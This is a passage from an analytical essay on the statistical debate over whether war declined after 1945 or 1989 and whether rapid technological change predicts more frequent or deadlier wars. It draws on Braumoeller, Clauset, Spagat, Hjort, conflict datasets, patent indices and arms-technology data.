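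He also changed which conflicts he counted. Wars are too rare to show much detail, so he used the list of militarized disputes. Pinker, whose thesis the book disputes, had objected to an early draft that many disputes could never become wars, for example when an American warship fires missiles at a country that cannot respond. Braumoeller agreed and kept only reciprocated uses of force, in which both sides used force. His measure of willingness is therefore

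$$\text{initiation rate} = \frac{\text{reciprocated uses of force that begin in a year}}{\text{pairs of states with an opportunity to fight}}$$

To find out when this rate changed, he compared the years before and after each possible date. He then shuffled the data thousands of times by computer to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Trying many dates makes it easier to find a false change, but the test accounts for this by running the same search on the shuffled data.

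### A gradual rise and then a sharp drop

Braumoeller found that the initiation rate rose gradually from 1816 until the end of the Cold War, when it fell by more than half. For comparison, he says war researchers are used to looking for causes that change the probability of conflict by about 5 percent.

According to the book's description on the bookseller jpc's website, there were nearly two centuries of steady increases before the drop. Braumoeller was more cautious in the interview, saying that for the most part nothing had changed over those two centuries and that gaps in the early data were a reason not to take the gradual rise too literally. He also added up all wars between states, between states and colonies or other outsiders, and between groups that were not states, and found no change point in the number that began per year over 200 years. He couldn't turn this total into a rate,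 because nobody knows how many colonies and peoples could have fought but didn't.

That flat total is evidence against a simple version of the claim that rapid technological change predicts more frequent wars, since weapons, transport and industry changed greatly while wars kept starting about as often. But this result depends on the Correlates of War lists. Counts from Project Mars, which covers the nineteenth century more fully, suggest a decline.

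The missing states are also a problem for the initiation rate. Around 1816 the list has only some twenty states, nearly all in Europe, so the early rate mostly describes Europe, while the later one describes the world. Braumoeller answers that adding the missing states would add opportunities for war as well as wars. India alone had about 525 princely states, and counting all their possible opponents might even lower the nineteenth-century rate. He argues that the missing states would have had to fight extremely often to raise that rate to the Cold War level.

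Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, reviews the book and agrees that wars between states did not become rarer during the Cold War. Reiter and two colleagues compiled a new list of wars with at least 500 battle deaths and found several since 1945 that the standard list omits, including one between France and Tunisia in 1961 and another between Indonesia and Malaysia later that decade.

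Gleditsch and Pickering's criticism of the dispute data also applies to Braumoeller, who used the same list. Counting only disputes in which both sides used force excludes most seizures of fishing boats, but border skirmishes from the 1830s that nobody recorded are still missing. Some of the rise before 1989 could therefore be due to more complete records.

Better records can't explain the drop after 1989, because coverage kept improving. But the drop does depend on how Braumoeller counts. According to Gleditsch and Pickering, the full list of disputes is one of the few sources that show no decline after the Cold War, and Harrison and Wolf's average rose from 38 pairs a year to 46. So at least part of the drop comes from leaving out one-sided incidents and dividing by the number of opportunities. The number of full-scale wars also fell, which supports Braumoeller.

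### Whether small wars still grow into large ones

Fewer conflicts would be less reassuring if each one had become more likely to grow. To test for this, Braumoeller plotted the share of wars that reached each size, using scales on which every step is a tenfold increase. The points lie close to a straight downward line, as expected under a power law. A shallower line means that a larger share of the wars that kill 10,000 people go on to kill 100,000.

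He compared the lines for earlier and later wars at many possible dates since 1815 and found no significant difference at any of them. The result was the same whether he used total battle deaths, deaths relative to the populations of the warring countries, or deaths relative to world population.

According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), a war that has killed 1,000 people in battle has about a 50 percent chance of becoming as devastating to the countries involved as the war over Kuwait in 1990 and 1991, which killed 20,000 to 35,000 fighters. It has a 2 percent chance of matching the First World War and a 1 percent chance of being more intense than any international war of the past two centuries.

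In the last figure, intensity means deaths relative to the population of the countries that fight. By that measure, the two deadliest wars since 1815 were Paraguay's war against Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in the 1860s and its war against Bolivia in the 1930s. Two small countries could therefore set a new record with far fewer deaths than in either world war.

In a separate estimate of total deaths, Braumoeller found that if wars continue to break out at a rate of 50 per century, the chance that at least one kills more than 1 percent of humanity in battle is about 13 percent per century, or about one in 360 for each war. Such a war would kill at least 70 million people, more than four times the battle deaths of the Second World War. Clauset's fitted power law gives about 19 percent per century for a war of that size, which is close, given how uncertain both estimates are.

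The tests of escalation rely on fewer than 100 wars, divided into an earlier and a later group. When asked whether the tests could have missed a real change, Braumoeller replied that the slopes for the two groups were so close that even ten times as many wars would not have revealed a significant difference. His answer assumes that adding wars would not have changed the estimates, and a sample this small can hide a real change, as it can in Clauset's tests. Nils Hjort, a statistician in Oslo, thinks that Braumoeller used the wrong tests. Hjort's group reported a slight decline in the deadliness of wars after the Korean War.

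Comparing slopes would also miss a change that made every war deadlier by the same proportion. If new weapons doubled the deaths in every war, wars of 10,000 deaths would become wars of 20,000 and wars of 100,000 would become wars of 200,000, but the share of wars that grew tenfold would stay the same, and so would the slope. The extra killing would appear mainly as more wars passing the threshold of 1,000 deaths. The unchanged slopes are therefore evidence about the extreme-war claim, but much weaker evidence about whether technology has made ordinary wars deadlier.

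Braumoeller finds no decline in deaths even though battlefield medicine has improved, and infers that armies may be trying to kill more people than before. His data start too late to include a possible earlier change in the pattern. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman found that wars between major powers became more prone to escalate after the Napoleonic era. He attributes this to mass conscription, while some historians credit the railways, which could carry huge armies to the front.

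### International orders and the place of technology

Braumoeller explains the changes in the initiation rate by the rise and fall of international orders. An order in this sense is a security arrangement among several states that includes at least one major power and rests on principles that could apply everywhere. One example is the Concert of Europe, in which the major powers agreed after Napoleon's defeat to prevent revolutions and settle disputes together. They largely kept the peace until the Crimean War of the 1850s. During the Cold War, the Western and Soviet blocs were each an order.

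| Approximate date | Change in the initiation rate | How clear it is | Braumoeller's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850s or 1860s | Rise | Depends on the version of the test | The Concert of Europe collapses |
| After the 1860s | Slight fall | Depends on the version of the test | Bismarck's alliances restrain the other powers |
| Early 1960s | Fall | Depends on the version of the test | The superpowers grow cautious after the Cuban Missile Crisis |
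| About 1989 | Fall of more than half | Clear | The Cold War ends |

He found that states in the same order seldom fight each other, states in rival orders fight more often, and states outside any order generally fight the most. A new order can therefore reduce fighting among its members while the world as a whole stays as violent as before.

The dates in the table can't be used to test this theory, because Braumoeller got the idea from seeing them on his graph. There have also been few orders to compare. When he and his students simulated the process on a computer, the formation of rival blocs did not by itself produce conflict between them. Danger may instead lead states to form blocs, as it did when the United States and the Soviet Union gradually came to see each other as threats after 1945.

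Reiter thinks the book is too pessimistic about what governments can do to prevent war, and points to trade, mediation and deterrence. In the review, Reiter noted that the world had gone from 2003 to 2020 without a clear interstate war, the longest such period since before Napoleon. But the list of interstate wars that Clauset analyzed also includes an 18-year gap between the start of one war and the start of the next, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended the recent peace in 2022.

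Technology plays almost no part in Braumoeller's account. The initiation rate was high in the early Cold War, when nuclear weapons, the obvious technological explanation for a decline, were new. The fall around 1962 might reflect fear of them, but Braumoeller attributes it to the superpowers' efforts to become more predictable to each other, though he calls this a hunch. The much larger fall around 1989 coincided with the collapse of the Soviet bloc, so a political explanation is more natural than a technological one.

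Braumoeller's measure may also miss some of technology's effect. If a country builds a fleet that can cross an ocean, his method treats the country as stronger, so more pairs of states count as having an opportunity to fight. If conflicts increase in the same proportion, the initiation rate stays the same, even though the fleet made the additional wars possible.

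## Whether war declined after 1945

The end of the Second World War is the best-known candidate for a point when the pattern of war changed. The historian John Lewis Gaddis started the modern debate in 1986 with the phrase "long peace". He meant that the United States and the Soviet Union had gone four decades without fighting each other directly, despite provocations that might once have led to all-out war. But as Spagat and colleagues point out, he also described those decades as a time of devastating limited wars and the largest accumulation of weapons in history.

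The political scientist John Mueller writes that serious authors in Europe and North America routinely praised war as heroic, cleansing and progressive before the First World War, and that hardly anyone did after 1918. By 1990 he thought war was becoming obsolete in the developed world (quoted in Spagat 2023, *The Decline of Conventional War*). Mueller admits that it is not completely clear why the First World War was such a turning point. Since the new attitude did not prevent the Second World War, it can't by itself explain a change in 1945.

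Pinker argues more broadly that every kind of violence he could analyze has declined, though not steadily. But his case that war has declined rests mainly on the long peace and what he calls the "new peace" after the Cold War. He also accepts that war sizes have a fat tail, and considers a war with 100 million deaths extremely unlikely but not astronomically so.

The simplest version of the thesis that war declined after 1945 rests on one measure, the world's battle deaths divided by its population. Using this measure, Bethany Lacina, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bruce Russett found in 2006 that the risk of dying in battle had fallen, unevenly, since the Second World War. Clauset, Braumoeller, and Cirillo and Taleb do not dispute this, but they object that a few lucky decades could produce the same fall even if the danger of an enormous war had stayed the same.

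### A quiet period under fixed rules

To test for a decline, Clauset looked at the deadliest quarter of the wars on the interstate list. Nineteen of these wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. Five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years, about half the earlier rate.

He compared this pattern with the same simulated histories he used for the era of the world wars. About 62 percent of them contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. He then extended the postwar pattern, with one large war every 12.8 years, and found that it would take about another hundred years to fall below 95 percent of the simulated histories. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would have reached that point only a few decades sooner.

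Both results depend on the comparison he chose. The 62 percent is the chance that a quiet stretch appears anywhere between 1823 and 2003, including in the nineteenth century, when the list has few wars of any size. The chance of one after 1939 is much lower. Of the 95 wars, 39 began after 1939. If each had a one in four chance of being large, about ten would be large on average, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 5 percent. But the 5 percent figure overstates how unusual the postwar period was, because people became interested in the years after 1939 only once they had turned out to be quiet.

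The hundred-year wait has a similar cause. Clauset's curves count all large wars since 1823. Because the simulations draw each war's size from the real list, the average simulated history has 24 large wars by 2003, the same as the real one. The shortage after 1939 cancels the surplus before it, so a gap between the real and simulated totals can only develop after 2003. A test of the postwar years alone would take less time.

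Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, add that the 5 percent threshold is arbitrary. If another hundred quiet years would be strong evidence against fixed rules, fifty would already be moderate evidence against them. They also propose a rival hypothesis, that wars with more than five million battle deaths became much rarer after 1945. No postwar war came close to that size, so we can't reject this hypothesis from the record either. Clauset's test therefore shows that luck is a possible explanation, but not that it is more likely than a real decline.

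### Searching for the date of a change

Another approach is to let the data suggest when the change happened. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, did this with the same 95 interstate wars. Instead of looking only at the tail, they modeled wars of every size. Hjort (2023), in *War, Peace .. and the Long Peace*, gives a curve of the kind they use for the chance that a war has at most $z$ battle deaths:

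$$\Pr(Z \le z) = \left[\frac{\left(\frac{z-1000}{\mu}\right)^{\theta}}{1+\left(\frac{z-1000}{\mu}\right)^{\theta}}\right]^{\alpha}$$

This distribution behaves like a power law for very large wars, and $\theta$ determines how fat the tail is. The scale $\mu$ stretches or shrinks the sizes of all wars in proportion (apart from the fixed minimum of 1,000 deaths), and $\alpha$ adjusts the shape. A fall in $\mu$ would make wars smaller without changing the slope of the tail, so a comparison of slopes like Braumoeller's would not detect it.

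Nygård and colleagues found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change toward smaller wars. In a separate test, Hjort found that the upper quartile of war sizes, the level that a quarter of wars exceed, changed significantly (p = 0.022), while the median did not. This suggests that the larger wars shrank but the typical war stayed about the same size. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars after the Korean War killed a quarter as many people as those before it. That ratio is less informative than Hjort's test because the two world wars account for most of the earlier deaths.

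The date of the change is uncertain. The same researchers first put it at 1965, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. The two estimates, 1950 and 1965, are the years in which two of the few very large postwar wars began, in Korea and Vietnam. With so few large wars, one of them can move the estimate by 15 years.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of changes and did not assume that war sizes follow a particular curve. They put wars in order of their start dates and looked for the best way to cut the series into segments:

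$$\min_{m,\,\tau}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } i) + f(m)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of cuts and $\tau$ their positions. The cost $C$ is high when a single distribution describes a segment badly, and the method gives extra weight to the tail. The penalty $f$ rises with each cut to offset the better fit that more cuts always produce.

Fagan and colleagues first tested methods on artificial series of power-law data, where they knew the right answer. Most standard methods failed, often by finding far too many changes. The two best differed only in how they set the penalty, and both sometimes found changes in series that had none. In those series, the method with the stricter penalty found at least one change about 45 percent of the time, and the one with the looser penalty found three or more about 64 percent of the time. Fagan and colleagues therefore trusted a date only if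 both methods found a change there.

For all four Correlates of War lists combined, Fagan and colleagues found candidate change points in 1913 and 1946 under both penalties. After dividing deaths by world population, they found more candidates, including 1883 and 1994, but the two penalties agreed less. They suspect that one of the postwar candidates reflects a sharp change in population in the 1950s rather than a change in war. For Gleditsch's revised list, they found candidates before the First World War, in the 1930s, after the Second World War and in 1994. The penalties agreed on none of these in raw numbers, but both gave 1994 after the deaths were adjusted for population. Wars between non-state groups showed no change.

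The two clearest dates fall on either side of the world wars. They are good evidence that 1914 to 1945 was exceptionally violent, but they don't establish that the world was more peaceful after 1946 than before 1913. The method also tests only for abrupt changes, so it could miss a gradual decline.

### Fewer wars in Project Mars

These tests all concern the size of wars. Spagat and colleagues used Project Mars to test whether wars also became rarer. They calculated how many wars would have begun from 1951 to 2011 if the rate from 1800 to 1950, about 1.34 new wars a year, had continued. They then repeated the calculation for every possible minimum size of war. The table shows three of these minimum sizes, using the lower estimates of battle deaths.

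| Wars included | Began 1800–1950 | Expected 1951–2011 at the earlier rate | Began 1951–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 203 | 82 | 49 |
| More than 4,178 battle deaths (the median) | 98 | 40 | 28 |
| More than 100,000 battle deaths | 10 | 4 | 4 |

If wars had kept starting at the same rate, the chance of seeing 49 or fewer would be less than 0.01 percent. For the larger half of wars, the chance of seeing 28 or fewer would be a little over 3 percent. There was no decline in wars with more than 100,000 deaths.

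Spagat and colleagues attribute the weak results for large wars to how few of them there were. Even for wars above the median size, their test would miss a real slowdown of 30 percent more than half the time, so the weak results do not show that nothing changed. But the last row also depends heavily on the baseline, because seven of the ten earlier wars began between 1900 and 1950. After 1950, wars above 100,000 deaths were less than half as frequent as in that half-century, but about twice as frequent as in the nineteenth century.

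They also used Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability of a decline. They started with a range of plausible onset rates for the period after 1950, centered on the average from 1800 to 1950, and revised it using the wars of 1951 to 2011. A rate drawn at random from the revised range is lower than one drawn from the original range 91 percent of the time, or 79 percent if the original range is centered on the average from 1900 to 1950. Both figures depend partly on the width of the original range. If the revised range is compared with the earlier average alone, 99 percent of it lies below that average in the first case and 94 percent in the second. For wars above about 30,000 battle deaths, however, the evidence is ambiguous and under some assumptions leans against a decline.

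Spagat and colleagues find that, in raw numbers, wars in the middle of the size range were larger after 1950 than before. They find a decline in size only after adjusting for population. Project Mars therefore supports a fall in the frequency of wars but not in their severity, while the interstate list gives some support to a fall in severity alone.

The evidence for 1950 as the turning point is also weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. Project Mars records about 1.5 new wars a year in the nineteenth century, 1.04 from 1900 to 1950 and 0.8 afterward, so much of the fall happened before 1950. If the rate from 1900 to 1950 had continued, the chance of so few wars afterward would have been about 7 percent, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a further decline.

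Spagat and colleagues support the date with historical evidence. In Korea, the North tried to conquer the South, then American-led forces tried to conquer the North, and both attempts ended in disaster. The researchers argue that Soviet and American leaders learned from the war to manage their rivalry, and that it introduced the idea of limited war, which American planners had hardly considered before. They attribute later declines to other causes, including United Nations peacekeeping and the end of most colonial wars.

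### Why the same wars yield opposite verdicts

Spagat and van Weezel changed Clauset's choices one at a time to see which ones mattered. They used Gleditsch's list, which has 362 interstate and civil wars up to 1945 and 212 from 1946 to 2007, and measured each war by battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world. For each level of deadliness, they took the share of earlier wars that reached it and calculated how likely it was that so few later wars would reach it if the share had not changed.

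Two of the 362 earlier wars killed at least 499 people per 100,000, the toll of the First World War. If every later war had the same chance of doing so, the probability that none of the 212 would is

$$\left(1-\frac{2}{362}\right)^{212} \approx 0.31$$

This is far from proof of a decline. With 1945 as the dividing line, the probability never fell below 5 percent for any war size examined. With 1950 as the line, it fell below 5 percent over a wide range of sizes, and below 1 percent for some. Moving the line put the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War among the earlier wars, so the eight deadliest wars for their time all came before it.

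A result that depends on five years and two wars is fragile, especially when researchers know in advance when those wars happened. Nygård and colleagues and Fagan and colleagues provide better evidence on this point because they searched for the date instead of fixing it beforehand.

Spagat and van Weezel's evidence of decline depended mostly on adjusting for population, and was much weaker without that adjustment. Their result is therefore little help in judging the claims about technology, which are better tested with raw figures.

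Excluding civil wars also weakened the result, probably because too few wars remained to detect a change. Replacing Gleditsch's list with the Correlates of War lists made little difference. The choice of dataset therefore seems to matter less for the size of wars than for their frequency, where Project Mars and the interstate list lead to opposite conclusions.

Researchers also disagree because some compare the slope of the tail and others compare its height. Spagat and van Weezel fitted power laws to interstate wars and found that the exponent, which measures the slope, was 1.54 up to 1945 and 1.55 afterward. But about 10 percent of the earlier wars killed 800,000 or more people in battle, compared with perhaps 5 percent of the later ones. A war that was already large was about as likely as before to grow ten times larger, but a smaller share of wars became large. These percentages are based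 on only a handful of wars, so the difference could be due to chance.

The evidence is strongest that small and medium-sized conventional wars became fewer. The evidence that large interstate wars became smaller is weaker, and there is too little data to tell whether another world war has become less likely.

### The record since Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Most of these datasets end between 2003 and 2011, before a marked increase in violence. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving a state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to a record eight in 2025. Thirteen conflicts reached the level of war, the most since 1992.

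Uppsala's data show about 244,600 deaths from organized violence in 2025, the second-deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. *Conflict trends* (Rustad 2026) also uses Uppsala's data but gives a total of more than 255,000. Uppsala's lower total includes about 76,500 deaths in deliberate attacks on civilians, largely in Sudan, and about 14,500 in fighting between non-state groups. Most of the remaining deaths were in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people.

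These figures weigh against the idea that the world has kept growing more peaceful since the Cold War. They matter less to the statistical dispute, partly because some of the eight conflicts between states, such as the fighting between India and Pakistan, don't meet Uppsala's definition of a war. The sudden rise is also recent, and a few violent years, like a few quiet decades, can occur without any change in the underlying risk of war.

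The war in Ukraine counts as a large war in Clauset's test. At his long-run rate, about three such wars would have begun between 2004 and 2025. If Ukraine was the only one, the chance of seeing one or fewer at that rate is about 21 percent. At the slower postwar rate, one or two would have been normal. The war is therefore consistent with either a constant risk of large wars or a reduced one.

Spagat and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in March 2023. They wrote that the war in Ukraine almost certainly already ranked in the deadliest quarter of conventional wars since 1800, but that one war could not reverse the patterns they had found. They estimated that four wars of that size between 2012 and 2031 would be enough to make the evidence for a decline in the largest wars inconclusive.

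Little new statistical work includes the invasion. Hjort's 2023 analysis extends the interstate list to 97 wars and still puts the change at 1950, though it is unclear whether he reran every test on the longer list. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the earlier list of 95 wars and combines it with a count of how often the word "anti-war" appears in print, an idea from Pinker. The method assumes that language and battle deaths changed at the same time. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is strong, and it is also close to what would need to be proved to support Mueller's thesis.

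The increase in conflicts between states may matter more than their small number suggests. Clauset and colleagues found that civil wars tend to become less intense once they are very large, while wars between states remain at risk of escalating further. But their data on the course of interstate wars cover only about twenty conflicts.

Defenders of the decline thesis have also narrowed it. *After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Is the Decline of War a Delusion?* (2024) argues that war has disappeared among developed countries and persists among less developed ones. The invasion fits this claim only if Russia or Ukraine counts as less developed, so the argument depends on how "developed" is defined. *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025) continued the debate in an exchange among 16 researchers.

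### What the dispute implies for technology

Between 1823 and the early twenty-first century, as armies went from muskets to guided missiles, the onset rate roughly doubled in the interstate list and fell by almost half in Project Mars. If it had risen in step with technology, it would have multiplied many times over. Any effect of technology on the worldwide rate of war was therefore modest, or something else offset it.

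The second possibility is hard to dismiss, because many of the proposed causes of peace are political. Peacekeeping and the lessons of Korea could have prevented wars that new weapons would otherwise have encouraged. Technology may also have both encouraged and discouraged war, since nuclear weapons could have deterred war between the powers that had them. Nuclear weapons can't fully explain the decline in Western Europe, where *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025) finds that wars involving great powers started to become rarer well before 1945.

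There have been too few of the largest wars to rule out a much bigger effect for them. Comparing the years before and after 1945 or 1950 is also a poor test of whether rapid invention brings war, because technology was changing quickly in both periods.

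## Setting the pace of technological change beside the record of war

To test whether rapid technological change leads to war, researchers first have to decide when technology changed rapidly. Some measure productivity growth, some count inventions, and others track how quickly inventions or weapons spread between countries. These measures often give conflicting results, even for the past forty years.

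### Productivity, patents and the spread of inventions

Economists measure productivity growth by taking the growth in a country's output and subtracting the part that additional labor and capital can explain. If output grows by 3 percent and the extra workers and machines account for 2 percentage points of that, productivity has grown by 1 percent. Better technology raises this remainder, but so does better management. An invention can also take decades to affect it.

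Patents record inventions more directly, but they vary enormously in importance. Counting how often later patents cite each one doesn't solve the problem. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had only 10 citations by 2018, while a method of swinging on a swing, which a five-year-old patented in 2002, had 11. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, instead compared the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010. They score each patent $j$ by

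$$q_j = \frac{FS_j}{BS_j}$$

where $FS_j$ is its total similarity to patents from the next ten years and $BS_j$ its total similarity to patents from the previous five. A high score means that a patent resembles later inventions more than earlier ones. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an alternating-current motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became common. Kelly and colleagues adjust the scores for differences between years, call the top 10 percent breakthroughs, and count the breakthroughs per head of the US population each year.

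The resulting index has three waves. The first, from 1870 to 1880, includes the telephone and electric lighting. The second, from 1920 to 1935, includes plastics and other chemicals, and the third, from 1985 onward, includes computing and genetics. A rise of one standard deviation in the index is associated with 0.5 to 2 percent higher annual productivity growth over the next ten years. But the method ranks pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth of all patents. A field that starts to patent more, as software did, can also look more inventive than it is. The index covers only US patents and dates them by grant date, so most of Enrico Fermi's patents on nuclear reactors count toward the 1950s, although his first reactor ran in 1942.

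A simple count of patents per person does not show the wave of invention in the 1920s and 1930s. It is almost flat from 1870 to 1930, dips until 1980 and then rises sharply. The pace of change in recent decades also depends on whether it is measured by breakthrough patents or productivity. Poets&Quants' *Breakthrough Innovations Are Alive and Well* (2019) reports that Kelly and colleagues accept the economist Robert Gordon's view that productivity growth has slowed, but consider the current wave of invention comparable to the earlier ones.

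Most countries invent little and import most of their technology, so technological change can also be measured by how fast inventions spread. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, followed twenty inventions, including railways, tractors and cellphones, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each country and invention, they calculated the yearly growth in the number of units per person, which averaged about 4.3 percent. They stopped tracking an invention once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that replacing telegrams with telephone calls would not count as a failure to adopt technology. Their measure covers far more of the world than US patents do, but it leaves out weapons and can miss the period when only one or two countries have an invention.

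### The Arms Technology Data

The Correlates of War project began publishing data on weapons in 2025. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) describes the data, which record the use of 29 weapons technologies, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone, between 1816 and 2023. They cover all states on the project's list except current states with fewer than half a million people.

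With the help of military historians and other experts, Hariri and Wingender looked for radical innovations. Some, such as the first tank, created a new category of weapon. Others greatly improved the range, reliability or rate of fire of an existing weapon and then came into wide use. The breech-loading rifle, loaded from the rear, qualified because it fired three to five times as fast as a muzzle-loader and soldiers could reload it lying down. Each generation of later tanks, fighter aircraft and helicopters counts as a new technology.

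The data come from about 500 sources, including intelligence reports, arms makers' sales records and old newspapers. For each state, weapon and year, they show whether the state did not yet use the weapon, used it, or had replaced it with something better. France, for example, used breech-loading artillery from 1877 and replaced it in 1898 with a gun that absorbed its own recoil, so that crews did not have to aim again after every shot. For 95.5 percent of the pairs of states and weapons, either the exact year of adoption is known or it is known to fall outside the period.

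They also calculate an overall level of weapons technology for state $i$ in year $t$:

$$I_{it} = \sum_j d_{ijt}$$

Here $d_{ijt}$ is 1 if the state has weapon $j$ or a more advanced one in the same category, and 0 otherwise. A state with automatic machine guns therefore also scores 1 for the older hand-cranked kind. The index counts a new rifle and a new jet as equal steps and does not measure how many of each a state owns.

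New weapons usually spread slowly until they have proved effective, then quickly. Prussia formally accepted a breech-loading rifle in 1841, but only a few of its allies copied it before the rifle helped defeat Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866. By 1870, only a few states were still without one. Recoil-absorbing artillery, tanks and jet fighters had not reached every state even after fifty years, probably because they cost much more than rifles. On average, the leading military powers adopted a new weapon five to ten years after the first country did.

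Measures of civilian technology reflect changes in weapons better in some regions than in others. Hariri and Wingender explain in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that weapons and civilian technology advanced together in Western Europe, partly because the same firms made both. Elsewhere, countries that were centuries behind in economic development were often only decades behind in weapons. A measure based on patents or productivity could therefore miss a rapid change in a poor region's weapons.

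The list of weapons has important gaps. Hariri and Wingender left out naval weapons, which are irrelevant to landlocked countries, and nuclear bombs, because they considered only conventional arms. They also left out ballistic missiles because they first collected the data to study how governments repress their own people. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) describes a newer version with 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles.

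Hariri and Wingender used the data to study who wins interstate wars. In 103 wars from 1816 to 2007, the side that started the war won about 70 percent of the time (counting a draw as half a win). It won 89 percent of the time when it had more advanced weapons than its opponent and 50 percent when it had less advanced ones. Part of this gap comes from other advantages, such as a larger population and more industry. They did not test whether wars start more often when weapons change quickly, and their sample can't be used to test this because it leaves out the years and pairs of states in which no war began.

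### Fast periods and large wars, decade by decade

Hariri and Wingender date the first appearance of each weapon, so the table below can set the weapons beside the wars. It puts the percussion-lock musket in the 1830s, when European armies adopted it, and leaves out the flintlock musket and the smoothbore field gun, which predate the data. The last column gives prominent examples of large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, in the decade they began. It is not a complete list.

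| Decade | New weapons | Wave of breakthrough patents | Large wars that began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820s | – | No data | Russo-Turkish War |
| 1830s | Percussion-lock musket | No data | – |
| 1840s | Breech-loading rifle, Minié rifle | – | – |
| 1850s | Rifled artillery | – | Crimean War |
| 1860s | Repeating rifle, hand-cranked machine gun, steel artillery | – | Paraguay's war against its neighbors |
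| 1870s | Breech-loading artillery, box-magazine rifle | 1870–1880 | Franco-Prussian War |
| 1880s | Automatic machine gun | – | – |
| 1890s | Recoil-absorbing artillery | – | – |
| 1900s | – | – | Russo-Japanese War |
| 1910s | Tank, attack aircraft | – | First World War |
| 1920s | – | From 1920 | – |
| 1930s | Metal-framed monoplane fighter | Until 1935 | Japan's invasion of China, Second World War |
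| 1940s | Improved tank, jet fighter, assault rifle, main battle tank | – | – |
| 1950s | Supersonic jet fighter | – | Korean War |
| 1960s | Second-generation battle tank, third-generation jet fighter, attack helicopter | – | Vietnam War |
| 1970s | Fourth-generation jet fighter | – | – |
| 1980s | Third-generation battle tank, second-generation attack helicopter | From 1985 | Iran–Iraq War |
| 1990s | Armed drone | Throughout | Eritrean–Ethiopian War |
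| 2000s | Stealth fighter | Throughout | – |

This comparison is illustrative and does not test whether technology causes war. It covers only a few periods of rapid technological change, and historians knew when the great wars happened before anyone compared them with inventions.

The years from 1900 to 1945 fit the claim best. Tanks, military aircraft and jets appeared in this period, along with a wave of breakthrough patents in chemicals and electricity. The economist Alexander Field, whose work Kelly and colleagues cite, called the 1930s the century's most technologically progressive decade, based on productivity. According to Clauset, ten large interstate wars began between 1914 and 1939, compared with nine in the previous 91 years.

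The match is looser in detail, since neither world war began during a wave of breakthrough patents. The First World War began 34 years after the first wave ended, and the Second World War began four years after the second. Inventions take time to reach armies, so a delay of a few years is plausible. But if the delay can be four years for one war and 34 for another, almost any record of wars would fit. Studies of fifty-year long waves have the same problem.

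After 1950, new generations of tanks, jets and helicopters arrived steadily, and breakthrough patents surged after 1985, yet few large interstate wars began. The historian Alex Roland reported in a 1997 conference paper, *Technology and War*, that war deaths fell by 82 percent between 1950 and 1995 while weapons became more lethal. The size of that fall depends partly on starting in 1950, the first year of the Korean War, but a fall in deaths as weapons became more lethal is still the opposite of what the severity claim predicts.

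The late nineteenth century is another poor fit. The automatic machine gun and recoil-absorbing artillery appeared in the 1880s and 1890s, soon after the first wave of breakthrough patents, but no interstate war between 1878 and 1903 was as deadly as the Franco-Prussian War. However, the interstate list leaves out most colonial wars of those years.

The result also depends on what counts as a new weapon. By the dates in the table, 1.2 new weapons appeared per decade from 1823 to 1913, 1.2 from 1914 to 1939 and 1.9 from 1940 to 2003. In the same periods, 1.0, 3.8 and 0.8 large wars began per decade, so large wars were least frequent when new weapons appeared fastest. But much of the increase in weapons after 1940 comes from counting each generation of tanks and aircraft separately. Only five entries started a new category: the machine gun in the 1860s, the tank and purpose-built attack aircraft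 during the First World War, the attack helicopter in 1967 and the armed drone in 1995. By that count, 1914 to 1939 had both the fastest change and the most frequent large wars, but the tank and attack aircraft can't have caused the First World War because they were developed during it.

### The missing direct test

No published study appears to test whether a measure of the pace of technological change predicts how often wars begin or how many people they kill. The closest is a regression in Milner and Solstad's *Online Appendix* that does the reverse, using the number of wars in the world to predict how fast countries adopt the twenty civilian inventions. They estimate that a doubling in the number of wars is associated with adoption about 0.8 percentage points a year faster, compared with the average of 4.3 percent.

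This link would appear if the frequency claim were true, but also if rivalry between states caused both wars and faster adoption, which is closer to Milner and Solstad's own theory. The estimate is also less certain than it seems, because the number of wars in the world has only one value per year, so the regression's 80,591 observations contain fewer than 200 separate values for it. The standard errors allow for similarities within each country and technology, but not for events that affect every country in the same year.

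Other work helps explain why a direct test would be difficult. In *Antecedents of the Digital Peace*, Pasley (2000) considers whether the spread of information technology might make relations between states more peaceful. If some technologies encourage war and others discourage it, a single measure of pace could show no effect even though both effects are real. Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, face a similar problem in testing whether trade prevents war. Trade grew after the Second World War as wars became less frequent, but technology, incomes and the number of democracies changed at the same time, so the effect of trade is hard to separate from the others.

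### How large an effect the record could reveal

Even with a perfect measure of technological change, there are few large wars to compare it with. Clauset's list has 24 in 181 years, so a thirty-year period should have about

$$24 \times \frac{30}{181} \approx 3.98$$

if nothing unusual is happening. Suppose researchers choose a thirty-year period of fast change before looking at the wars, and large wars arrive as a Poisson process. The chance of at least nine large wars with no effect from technology is then

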